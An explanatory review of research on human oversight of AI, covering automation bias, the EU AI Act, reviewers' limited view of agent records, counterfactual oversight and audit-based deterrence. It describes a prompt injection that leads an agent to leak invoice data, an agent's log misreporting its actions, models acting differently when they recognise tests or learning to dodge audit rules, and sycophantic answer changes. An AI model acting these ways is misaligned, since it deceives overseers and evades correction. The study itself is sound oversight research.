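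The stronger argument for recording reviewers' first judgments is that an organisation can then count how often the system's answer corrects reviewers and how often it misleads them. But reviewers have to do the work themselves, which takes longer than checking an answer.

Hiding an automated monitor's verdict has a much smaller downside. The team in the running example that reads 150 flagged and 50 unflagged decisions could mix them without labels. Reviewers would then have no reason to read the decisions that the monitor had passed less carefully. This should reduce errors of omission, though none of these experiments tested it.

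In Recchia and colleagues' first study, discussion with the model multiplied the odds that participants gave its answer by about five on average, but only by about three if they had first read arguments for both answers. Participants who read both sides were also more accurate when the model was wrong. But this was an exploratory result, and the planned test found no significant gain in overall accuracy (73% with the arguments and 69% without). Participants who read both sides also gave less accurate probabilities.

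Explanations of the system's answer have a weaker record. Jabbour and colleagues found that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased recommendations. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which misleading explanations reduced performance even when the suggestion was correct. An explanation helps if it lets the reviewer check the answer against independent information, but a fluent argument for a wrong answer may make that answer more convincing.

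Accountability looks more promising than bonuses as a way to reduce automation bias. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found less automation bias among people held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Bonuses had no consistent effect in Beck's experiment or in Recchia's first study. This may be because having to justify a decision changes how people examine it, while a bonus mainly makes them want to be right, which many already do.

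Training has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. The physicians in Pakistan had all taken the course on AI, and those given flawed recommendations still scored 14 points lower, though the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Beck and colleagues found that seeing three wrong figures at the start did not make workers more vigilant later, but nobody told them the figures were wrong. Neither study tested training on a particular system's known errors, which could well work better because reviewers would know where to look.

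Finally, a system can withhold its answer when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm to clinicians' decisions overall but increased false negatives. Clinicians may have taken a withheld answer as a sign that nothing was wrong. A message that the system could not assess the case might help, but it would have to be clearly different from an all-clear.

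### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses automation bias by name. It requires the provider of a high-risk system (usually the company that develops it) to enable the people who oversee the system "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, although reviewers are subject to others, including confirmation bias.

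The requirement does not apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as education and criminal proceedings, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

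Under the Act, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills (Article 26). Only the provider has to enable those people to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object to this division because the causes of the bias include motivation and the organisation of work as well as the system's design. For example, a hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must review in an hour, whatever warnings the software company puts on the screen.

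Knowing about automation bias is also of little practical use to reviewers on its own. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) draws on a theory that effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct and the motivation to do the job properly. Awareness of the bias adds a little to their knowledge and perhaps to their self-control. In the study's workshops, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about looking for the AI's particular strengths and weaknesses, which requires information about the system's errors rather than about human psychology.

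Enforcement will be difficult too. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that proving automation bias requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, which is unknown for many decisions. They suggest that the technical standards being written for the Act should refer to current research on the bias, and ask whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly. Results from planted errors would give regulators a number to compare, whereas a paragraph in the manual can satisfy a requirement to make people aware of the bias.

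## What reviewers cannot see

An alert reviewer who isn't swayed by the system's answer can still approve a harmful decision, because the evidence of harm may be missing from the record or in a form the reviewer can't interpret. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. During the task, the agent reads malicious instructions in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. Nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's instruction, so a careful reviewer may well approve it.

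Missing evidence limits reviewers' sensitivity, the share of harmful decisions they catch. Suppose the harm is visible in the record for 60% of harmful decisions, and reviewers recognise 80% of those but approve all the rest. Their sensitivity is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. Even perfect attention or more reviewers could not raise it above 60%.

### The plan, a single action and the finished result

A person could check the agent's plan for the invoice task, a single action or the finished result. The plan might be to collect the invoices, compare them with the payments, calculate the totals and send them to the auditor. A reviewer who read it could spot a missing step or a misunderstanding, such as an intention to send every invoice. The reviewer could not spot the leak, because the agent wrote the plan before it read the vendor's note. In general, reading a plan can't reveal mistakes the agent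 makes in carrying it out or how it reacts to what it finds along the way.

A reviewer asked to approve one action can see faults in the action itself, such as a forbidden recipient or the wrong amount of money. To recognise the leak, the reviewer would also need to know the user's original restriction and the file's history. Opening the attachment would be enough in this case, but not if the agent had calculated harmless-looking totals from a source it had no permission to use.

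The agent might finish by reporting that the accounts reconcile and the auditor has the file. A reviewer can check the totals but can't tell from them what else the agent sent, and the auditor already has the raw rows. *OSGuard* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents that operate a computer, scores safety separately from success because an agent can act unsafely and still reach its stated goal.

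The final answer may not come from the agent. Wang and colleagues scanned the logs of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Someone who read only the answer could not have known this.

### Three studies of what people find in agent records

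*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find errors in the records of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. The display showed the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked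 and the other because they happened to be watching.

The record could also be false. One participant ordering food read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

The second study asked participants to judge finished answers using three kinds of summary. A flowchart displayed the agent's main steps. A short text explained the answer, with links to screenshots. A specification listed what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They took longest with the specification, at about 525 seconds per answer compared with 390 for each of the others. Each kind of summary came with different questions, so some of these differences may reflect how hard the questions were.

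People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. This is a poor test of the answer, because an agent can follow a sensible sequence of steps and still get one of them wrong. The flowchart probably encouraged the mistake by drawing attention to the sequence.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added a specification to the original display and linked each requirement and assumption to highlighted passages and screenshots. New participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong.

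| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Based on counts calculated from the published averages, the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that participants no longer rejected. The new interface did not help them catch any more errors. It seemed to help them find errors about 15% faster, but with so few participants, the 95% interval for the effect on time includes zero.

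The rise in confidence is more worrying, because with the new interface, people who missed an error were more confident (4.8) than people who found one (4.2). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside requirements marked as complete contributed. They had prepared these ticks by hand from the agent's reasoning, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got one.

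Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves. This may have hidden a difference between the two displays. The study also probably overstates how many errors people would find in everyday use, when few would make that effort.

### Confidence in code with silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study in which 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The code had to pass automated checks before participants could hand it in. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

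Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix one, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded, so asking these reviewers how sure they were would have revealed almost nothing about which code was wrong. Time spent on the task was a better sign, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on the others.

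The researchers traced where each of the 43 failures occurred:

- In 6, the participant relied on the required checks alone.
- In 23, the participant did something more, but it was too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.
- In 5, the participant tested for a plausible but different problem.
- In 5, the participant produced output that exposed the defect but did not recognise what it meant.
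- In 4, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

In one task, for example, the code had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it with a cancelled charge looks thorough but doesn't reveal the defect, whereas testing it with a charge and an equal refund does, because the balance should be zero. Participants could see all the code throughout, so the record was technically complete. Most of those who failed either didn't think of the right test or lacked the skill to see the defect by reading the code.

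Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which is a reason not to assume that frequent users of agents are qualified reviewers. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends that organisations assign oversight only when reviewers have the time, training, authority and domain expertise to intervene meaningfully. In the programming study, less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident, so organisations can't count on reviewers to notice when a case is beyond them.

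After the first three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had performed. Their success with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. They aimed their additional checks better and interpreted the results more accurately, though they did not make such checks more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Most reviewers of deployed systems never receive such prompt feedback on what they missed.

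A visible failure also seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

The overall rate of 39% should not be taken as typical of real programming. Success varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, and at least one participant admitted to trying less hard because nothing was at stake. The finding that confidence is barely related to success seems more likely to hold elsewhere, especially since Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found something similar with a different kind of agent.

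### Four forms of oversight work

People can also make up for what a record omits by acting earlier. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four forms of oversight among developers: limits set beforehand, joint planning, live monitoring and review afterwards. Each gives people access to different information.

Limits set beforehand don't require anyone to see the action, but someone has to foresee the danger. In the invoice task, a rule against sending any file that the agent built from raw invoice rows would stop the leak, but a rule against sending files to unapproved recipients would not. Limits set beforehand can be far more effective than sparse review. In the running example, a rule that prevented 1% of the 100 daily harmful decisions would stop one a day, whereas the team that reads 200 random decisions with 80% sensitivity corrects 0.16.

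Joint planning lets a person supply context that the agent lacks, such as which website to trust or why the auditor should receive only totals. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) tested four strategies with 48 participants on the live web. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely they involved the person. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but people's success at intervening once such an action was visible did not improve as much. Planning therefore seems to reduce the number of errors reviewers have to catch more than it improves their ability to catch them.

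A person monitoring an agent live can stop an action if they notice it in time. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs. Supervision helped people avoid the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, largely because they ended a task when the agent did something unexpected. But eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen beside it, and often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly.

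Reviewers who check a run after it ends can see all of it and its outcome, but they also have the most material to review, and some damage is already permanent. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that even experienced developers had difficulty reviewing agent-written code and settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Their interviews describe how people work but don't measure how many errors each kind of oversight catches.

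Live monitoring and later review require more than seeing the agent's actions. According to a primer from the Social Science Research Council, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, people must also know what the system can and can't do, have real control over it, and be able to intervene before a small deviation becomes a serious failure. For example, a biologist might see a wrong step only after the agent has used up the sample, when it is too late to do anything about it.

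### Fuller records and reading time

Hossain and colleagues measured the effect of showing reviewers more context. Their 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which violated the user's instructions. One group saw only a short description of the requested action, and a second also saw its exact details. A third saw the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth saw the same facts as the third, plus a statement of the relevant events' combined consequence.

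The first three columns of figures below are measured. The last is the calculated number of harmful decisions a reviewer would catch in ten hours of random review at the running example's base rate of 0.1%, assuming that every decision takes the median time and the refusal rates stay the same.

| Record | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time | Harmful decisions caught in ten hours |
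|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 16.3 s | 0.99 |
| Exact details | 57% | 10% | 23.4 s | 0.87 |
| Instructions and full log | 68% | 13% | 38.6 s | 0.63 |
| Same facts with linked consequence | 76% | 14% | 33.2 s | 0.82 |

Fuller records made reviewers better at judging requests, not just more cautious. Their d′, the measure of sensitivity in signal detection theory, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 with the linked consequence. But reviewers with the short description catch the largest number of harmful decisions in ten hours, because they read about twice as many cases.

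This does not make short descriptions better in general. A team that reads them will mostly find the kinds of harm they show, and may wrongly conclude that other kinds don't occur. Fuller records are clearly worth the time when someone has to approve every action of a certain type, such as deletions. Coverage is then the same with either kind of record, and seeing the linked consequence would let reviewers stop 76 of 100 harmful actions instead of 45. All of these rates would probably be lower in practice, where far fewer than half of the requests are harmful.

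### Reports that link claims to evidence

A report that links each claim to its evidence could give reviewers the context they need without making them read the whole log. In the invoice example, a reviewer using Hossain and colleagues' interface sees the claims that the attachment contains material from raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor, and can open the two events that support them. The interface quotes the user's restriction but leaves the reviewer to decide whether the action breaks it.

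The evidence that the linked statement works better than a log is promising but weak. Reviewers approved 24% of harmful requests with the statement and 33% with the log. After adjustment, the difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Reviewers also decided about five seconds faster with the statement. But people most need help reconstructing what happened when a violation depends on a chain of several earlier steps, and in those cases reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each display.

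The experiment also assumed that the statements were correct and complete. In a separate test, the software that produces them detected 89% of 120 violations. In the worst case, reviewers would approve every violation that the software missed. If they otherwise performed as they did in the experiment, they would refuse 0.89 × 0.76 = 68% of harmful requests, the same as with the plain log.

It also matters who selects the evidence. Hossain and colleagues' software records the agent's actions rather than its description of them, which avoids the problem with the green ticks. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which collects users' accounts of failures, similarly suggests screenshots or short video replays so that users can verify how the agent did the work. Asking the agent to point out its own problems looks less promising. Wang and colleagues found that in 88% of the failed runs where the record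 contradicted the error before the failure, no agent acted on that evidence.

For longer tasks, software has to find the important decisions among thousands of routine ones. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that groups pieces of evidence by the behaviour they document and links them to their sources. In one example, a program that should give credit only for exactly matching answers now accepts answers with a similar meaning. All the existing tests still pass, but the scores no longer measure the same thing. Eight language models were tested as monitors, and in most settings the method made them better at identifying such decisions and locating the evidence.

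The results were weaker on 100 real coding sessions, in which the models had to find a decision that the user later objected to. No model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures. The test excluded decisions that users never noticed, although a report would be most useful for those. The main experiments measured how well models find evidence, so they don't show whether the evidence would help human reviewers catch more errors.

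A report can't link to evidence that the agent never collected. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, the agent had to find every tuna appetiser on a recipe website, and it often failed because it didn't scroll down to the relevant section. Even if every recipe it listed had a perfect citation, the list would still have been incomplete. Participants in the later studies asked for information about what the agent had looked for and not found, and about sources it had not consulted. A reviewer can check for such omissions only by repeating part of the search.

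An organisation could estimate how much harm its records fail to show by using past cases in which harm later came to light. It would give reviewers each record as it stood at the time of the decision, then ask an expert who knows the full case whether the record contained enough evidence to recognise the harm. If the records usually did, the organisation should work on its reviewers' attention, training or expertise. If they usually did not, better reviewers would make little difference, and the organisation would have to change what it shows them.

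## How the prospect of review affects the system's behaviour

Review changes a system's behaviour only if the developer trains the system on the results, or if the system can anticipate review and act on that expectation. A deployed model's parameters usually stay fixed until the developer updates them, so verdicts that are only logged do not affect it. For example, reversing a harmful payment does not by itself change how the system will handle the next one like it.

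Training can also make a model behave as if it anticipated review. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the economics of crime to language models in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. They use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. A model often penalised in training for careless deletions may become careful with deletions without estimating its chance of being caught.

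### The counterfactual loop

Christiano's counterfactual loop lets a few reviews influence every decision. As he describes it in *Human in counterfactual loop*, the system goes through these steps each time it needs a person's judgment:

1. A random draw decides whether to ask a person. Christiano's example probability is 0.001%, which would mean one decision a day in the running example.
2. Whatever the result of the draw, the system predicts what the person would say if asked.
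3. The system acts on its prediction.
4. If the draw selected the case, a person studies it and gives a judgment, possibly long after the action.
5. The judgment becomes training data for later predictions.

Suppose a bank's system is about to release €5,000 to an account opened the day before. Reviewers see very few such decisions, but the system predicts that a reviewer would want to phone the customer first, so it holds the payment and asks for a call.

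Reviewers can take their time because the system acts without waiting for them. A reviewer could spend hours on a decision that the system made in a second, or a committee could discuss it. The system then learns to predict a careful judgment instead of a hurried one. Christiano thinks a good prediction of someone's considered view could be better than live supervision by the same person, especially when decisions are fast or emotionally charged.

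The probability of review can be tiny but not zero. The system predicts what the person will say if the case is randomly selected for review. If no case could ever be selected, there would be no answers to compare the predictions with, and so no way to correct a faulty predictor. Reviewers also need some practice to remember what they are looking for. Christiano considers this a weak requirement, since one person could oversee thousands of machines and still review a few decisions a day.

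How many judgments the predictor needs depends on what it already knows. In Christiano's example, a system that hears someone say "Please be careful with those boxes" can infer that the person would object to dropping them, without having seen any dropped boxes. In a 50,000-round simulation in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023), a forecaster that requested only a small share of the correct answers did almost as well as one that saw them all. This gives some support for learning from few answers, but the forecaster only had to learn which existing forecasts to trust, which is much easier than predicting how a person would judge an unfamiliar action.

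### Why reviewed and unreviewed decisions should not differ

Developers usually collect and label training examples before they deploy a system. These examples may become outdated or contain accidental patterns that don't hold in use. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano argues that developers can avoid both problems by drawing examples at random from live decisions, provided they do so after the system has decided.

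When the system makes a decision, its behaviour can depend only on the information it has at that moment. If the draw comes later and is unpredictable, that information reveals nothing about whether a person will review the case. The system therefore can't behave one way in reviewed cases and another way in the rest, and the probability of harm is the same in both:

P(harmful | reviewed) = P(harmful | not reviewed)

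A teacher who collects 500 essays and then draws one to mark uses the same principle. The students can't save their effort for the one that will be marked, because nobody knows which it will be.

This guarantee applies to the underlying rates, so a particular sample can still look better or worse than the rest by chance. It also applies to actual harm, not just the harm that reviewers recognise, and reviewers may miss whole kinds of error.

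### What the guarantee requires

The system must not be able to tell which decisions have been randomly drawn for review. Suppose a company always runs those decisions on a separate server, and the system can detect which server it is on. Training would then correct mistakes only on that server, and the system might keep making them elsewhere, even without any intention to deceive. *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a version of the loop in which the draw happens before the decision. This is just as safe as drawing afterwards if the result stays hidden, but drawing afterwards leaves nothing for the system to detect.

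Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, which weakens the assumption that the system cannot distinguish reviewed decisions from unreviewed ones. The problem is greatest for staged cases, such as planted commands and evaluations before deployment, because artificial details can reveal that they are tests. A real decision selected for review after the system has made it has no such details, so it is better evidence of how the system normally behaves.

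In a Future of Life Institute profile (Kumar, 2016), Paul Christiano suggests reviewing the decisions on which feedback would most reduce uncertainty. This makes each review more valuable for training, but it gives up the guarantee that random review provides, so some reviews would still have to be random.

The reviewer's judgment should also be independent of the system's prediction. Wei Dai makes this point in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, which discusses the same method under another name. If reviewers see the predicted verdict first and it sways them, the prediction will seem accurate partly because it changed the answer. The experiments on automation bias found that reviewers are easily swayed this way. Dai at first thought that keeping the judgment independent of the prediction would rule out self-confirming predictions,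 but he has since changed his mind.

The system has to keep learning for as long as it is in use. If a payment system starts receiving a new type of invoice, verdicts on last month's invoices may not help it. Reviews will eventually include the new type, but Dai warns that the system might perform very badly while it adjusts.

The loop also needs an adequate predictor. In a project summary that Kumar quotes, Christiano identifies wrong predictions of the human operator as the danger to avoid. He argues that if predictions are good, any remaining failure is one that human oversight would also have allowed, so errors in the human judgments that the system predicts still matter. He proposes a test that an organisation could run before relying on the loop. The organisation would record the circumstances of past decisions, have people deliberate on them at length, and check whether the system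 or a person working at normal speed better predicted their conclusions.

Finally, the harm from each error must be tolerable, because the system learns only after errors have happened. If the system needs M caught errors to learn to avoid a mistake, about M/(coverage × sensitivity) harmful decisions occur first. With M = 10 and a sensitivity of 0.5 in the running example, that is 10,000 harmful decisions over 100 days. If the harm came equally from ten unrelated kinds of mistake, each requiring ten caught examples, learning to avoid any one of them would take about 1,000 days. A predictor that generalises well could need far fewer examples.

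In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano makes the condition about harm more precise. Write ρ for the most harm that one decision can do, k for the number of decisions the system makes before training on new data takes effect, and T for the total number of decisions. The aim is that the total loss, compared with a system that behaves as people want, grows no faster than in proportion to:

ρk√T

If the system runs for four times as long, this limit only doubles, so the average loss per decision falls. But the limit is useful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. In the running example, a company that retrains once a week has a k of 700,000. The proof also requires correct feedback and a simpler kind of model than a neural network. Christiano argues informally that neural networks should behave similarly.

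A system that is prepared to do serious harm once can satisfy the guarantee and still be dangerous. It would act the same way whether or not that decision was randomly selected for review, and any review would come after the damage. Christiano also warns that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of individually minor decisions that people don't understand.

### Deterrence by rare penalties

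The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from a crime against the probability and severity of punishment. If g is the gain from a harmful decision and F is the penalty when a reviewer catches it, deterrence requires:

coverage × sensitivity × F > g

In the running example with s = 0.5, coverage × sensitivity is 0.001, so F must exceed 1,000g.

The inequality also applies to a system that doesn't predict punishment, if training rewards its unreviewed decisions. Suppose a customer-service system earns one point whenever a customer marks a reply as helpful, and inventing a generous refund policy always earns the point. Reviewers catch one invented policy in 1,000 and subtract F points each time. Training responds to the average combined reward, so it reinforces inventing policies unless F is more than 1,000.

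The counterfactual loop avoids this problem if only reviewers' judgments train the predictor, because unreviewed decisions then receive no reward. An ordinary correction is enough, whatever share of decisions is reviewed. If that share fell to a tenth, the loop would learn about ten times more slowly, whereas deterrence with the same penalty would stop working.

A developer could in principle make up for low coverage with an enormous penalty, but the system would then have to learn from a signal that is nearly always absent and occasionally huge. The table shows the smallest penalty that offsets the gain at three levels of coverage, with s = 0.5. The last column shows how many harmful decisions are needed to estimate the average penalty with a standard error of 10%.

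| Coverage | Penalty needed | Chance of no penalty in 100 harmful decisions | Harmful decisions needed for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,000g | 90% | 100,000 |
| 2% | 100g | 37% | 10,000 |
| 20% | 10g | less than 0.01% | 900 |

The average penalty is the same in every row. At 0.2% coverage, however, one day's decisions would usually include rewards for harmful behaviour but no penalties, so training on them would reinforce that behaviour. When a penalty was applied, it would be large enough to discourage everything the system had done in that case, including what it did right. Developers can limit the size of each training update to keep learning stable, but this also weakens the penalty that deterrence depends on.

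False alarms also lead to larger penalties. With a specificity of 99% and a penalty of 1,000g, every acceptable decision carries an expected penalty of 0.02g. If the system gains less than that by acting, it does better by doing nothing. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a coding model without also training its auditor, the model similarly abstained from almost every task, though perhaps for other reasons.

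Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, compared frequent mild audits with rare severe ones. They trained small language models to write answers that score well with a reward model, which is itself trained on judgments of quality. For a random share of answers, two stronger reward models did the scoring instead and imposed a penalty if the original score was much too high. With the expected penalty held constant, auditing 20% of answers rather than 2% raised the trained model's win rate in quality comparisons by about 4 percentage points, and rare severe audits were barely better than none.

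This agrees with the calculation above, but an audited answer also received a more accurate score, so some of the improvement may have come from better feedback rather than more certain fines. The auditors were programs, which don't tire or lose concentration as human reviewers do.

The same experiment gives a reason to keep audits unpredictable. When the researchers audited only answers whose score exceeded a second reward model's score by a fixed margin, the trained models produced slightly more answers than expected just below that margin. This is an early sign that models can learn during training to evade a rule for choosing audits. Random audits were just as effective per audit.

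Severe penalties can also reduce auditing. In the theoretical model of Agarwal and colleagues, an auditor gains from catching bad answers but pays for every audit. At equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the share of good answers depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs. If the designer doubles the gap between the reward for a good answer and the penalty for a bad one, the auditor checks half as often and the share of good answers stays the same. This equilibrium is generally unstable, so it doesn't predict what a real system will do. But a company might well cut its review team after a run of clean results, and it would then need a higher penalty to get the same effect.

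### Yielding to a mistaken reviewer

A reviewer can also influence a decision directly, by challenging it while the system is still working. A language model can respond to the challenge without retraining, because the challenge becomes part of its input. This is useful when the reviewer is right, but a mistaken reviewer may lead the model to give up a correct answer. Agreeing with a person's false belief in this way is called sycophancy.

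Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whether hotel reviews were genuine and then contradicted every answer. The models changed their answers in 15.5–34% of trials and became less accurate overall. The size of the loss is uncertain because the paper reports 6.3 percentage points, but its counts of changed answers imply about 13. Even people find the task hard, so the models may have had little reason to be confident in their first answers.

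Misleading suggestions also affect newer models. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), every model tested, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, lost accuracy when exercises came with such suggestions. Good performance without the suggestions gave only limited protection. DeepSeek and Qwen were among the best performers, but became highly vulnerable when the suggestion came with a wrong explanation written by another model.

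Small open models can give in much more often when challenged. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on mathematical and medical questions, using rebuttals that escalated from simple disagreement to citations. The models abandoned correct answers at rates of 43% to 68%.

A model's response to review depends heavily on whether the reviewer proposes an answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested the effect of disagreement separately from the effect of a proposed answer. Models often adopted a proposed answer, whether it was right or wrong. One model had repeated 81 errors when asked again. Supplying the correct answer fixed 75–95% of them, while asking once more or starting a new conversation fixed almost none. Disagreement without a proposed answer unsettled correct answers but rarely fixed wrong ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with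 Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise found that every model tested gave in more often when the challenge named a specific wrong answer.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, is more optimistic about simple disagreement. Four small models answered multiple-choice questions and were then told, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With room for a long reply, one model, Qwen3-4B, abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers but fixed 43.2% of its wrong ones, raising its accuracy from 66% to about 72%. When replies were cut off at 96 tokens (fragments of words), it fixed only 12.3% of its wrong answers. Tran tested short answers, which may explain why the two studies disagree.

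Whether a challenge helps on average depends on how often the system was right to begin with. By Lee's rule, it helps only if the system's initial accuracy is below:

correction rate / (correction rate + abandonment rate)

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this is 43.2/(43.2 + 13.6), or 76%. In the running example, only about 5% of reviewers' flags are correct. If reviewers challenged 100 flagged decisions and the system responded as Qwen3-4B did, it would fix about 2 of the 5 harmful decisions and spoil about 13 of the 95 acceptable ones. A larger model making real decisions could have quite different rates, but it would still spoil more decisions than it fixed unless it was far better at recognising when the reviewer was wrong.

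Making a model less likely to change its answers under pressure is not a good solution. Lee did this in some models by altering their internal activity, but wherever it worked, the models also became less likely to correct real mistakes. Telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect, though Lee tested this only with short replies.

A system's agreement with a challenge is weak evidence that the reviewer was right. An organisation can keep the original answer and, if the system changes it, send both answers to a second person without revealing which came first. In the counterfactual loop, the system acts before the review, so a mistaken verdict can't change that decision, but it can still enter the training data.

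## How reviewers' errors enter training

A reviewer's mistaken judgement can enter training in three ways. A developer may train the system to copy reviewers' corrections. It may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare outputs, the developer fits a reward model to their preferences, and further training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Or it may treat any decision that drew no objection as an example of good behaviour.

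### Random error and shared bias

Suppose people compare two ways of answering a complaint, A and B, and 70% of their true judgments favour A. If 20% of the labels flip at random, through slips or haste, the share of labels favouring A is:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%

A still wins, and more data makes this clearer. The 95% interval runs from about 52% to 72% with 100 labels, and from 61% to 63% with 10,000. A developer who knows the flip rate can recover the true figure with the Rogan–Gladen correction: (0.62 − 0.2)/(1 − 2 × 0.2) = 70%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a training method that makes the same kind of correction. The method fails when half the labels flip, because the labels then contain no information.

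Now suppose the errors all lean towards B. People whose true judgment favours A choose B 40% of the time because it sounds more polished, and people who favour B never make a mistake. Only 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of labels then favour A. With 10,000 labels, the developer would be almost certain that most people prefer B. The developer couldn't detect the problem from the labels alone, because a true preference for B could produce the same labels. They would have to compare some labels with more careful judgments of the same cases.

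Labeling errors can weaken a reward model while barely reducing its accuracy, so a developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss the damage. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on a public set of human preferences after swapping some of the labels. Swapping 10% at random reduced the models' accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank steadily as more labels were swapped. It halved when 16% were swapped for a small model and 33% for a larger one.

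When Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing pairs where one answer was clearly better, the small model reversed 23% of its preferences. When the swaps were made on the closest pairs instead, it reversed 40%, nearly as many as the 44% it reversed when Wu swapped half of all labels at random. This is worrying because people probably make most of their mistakes in close cases. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. It estimates that label noise in four public datasets ranges from 1.4% to 48%, though some of what it counts as noise may be difference of opinion.

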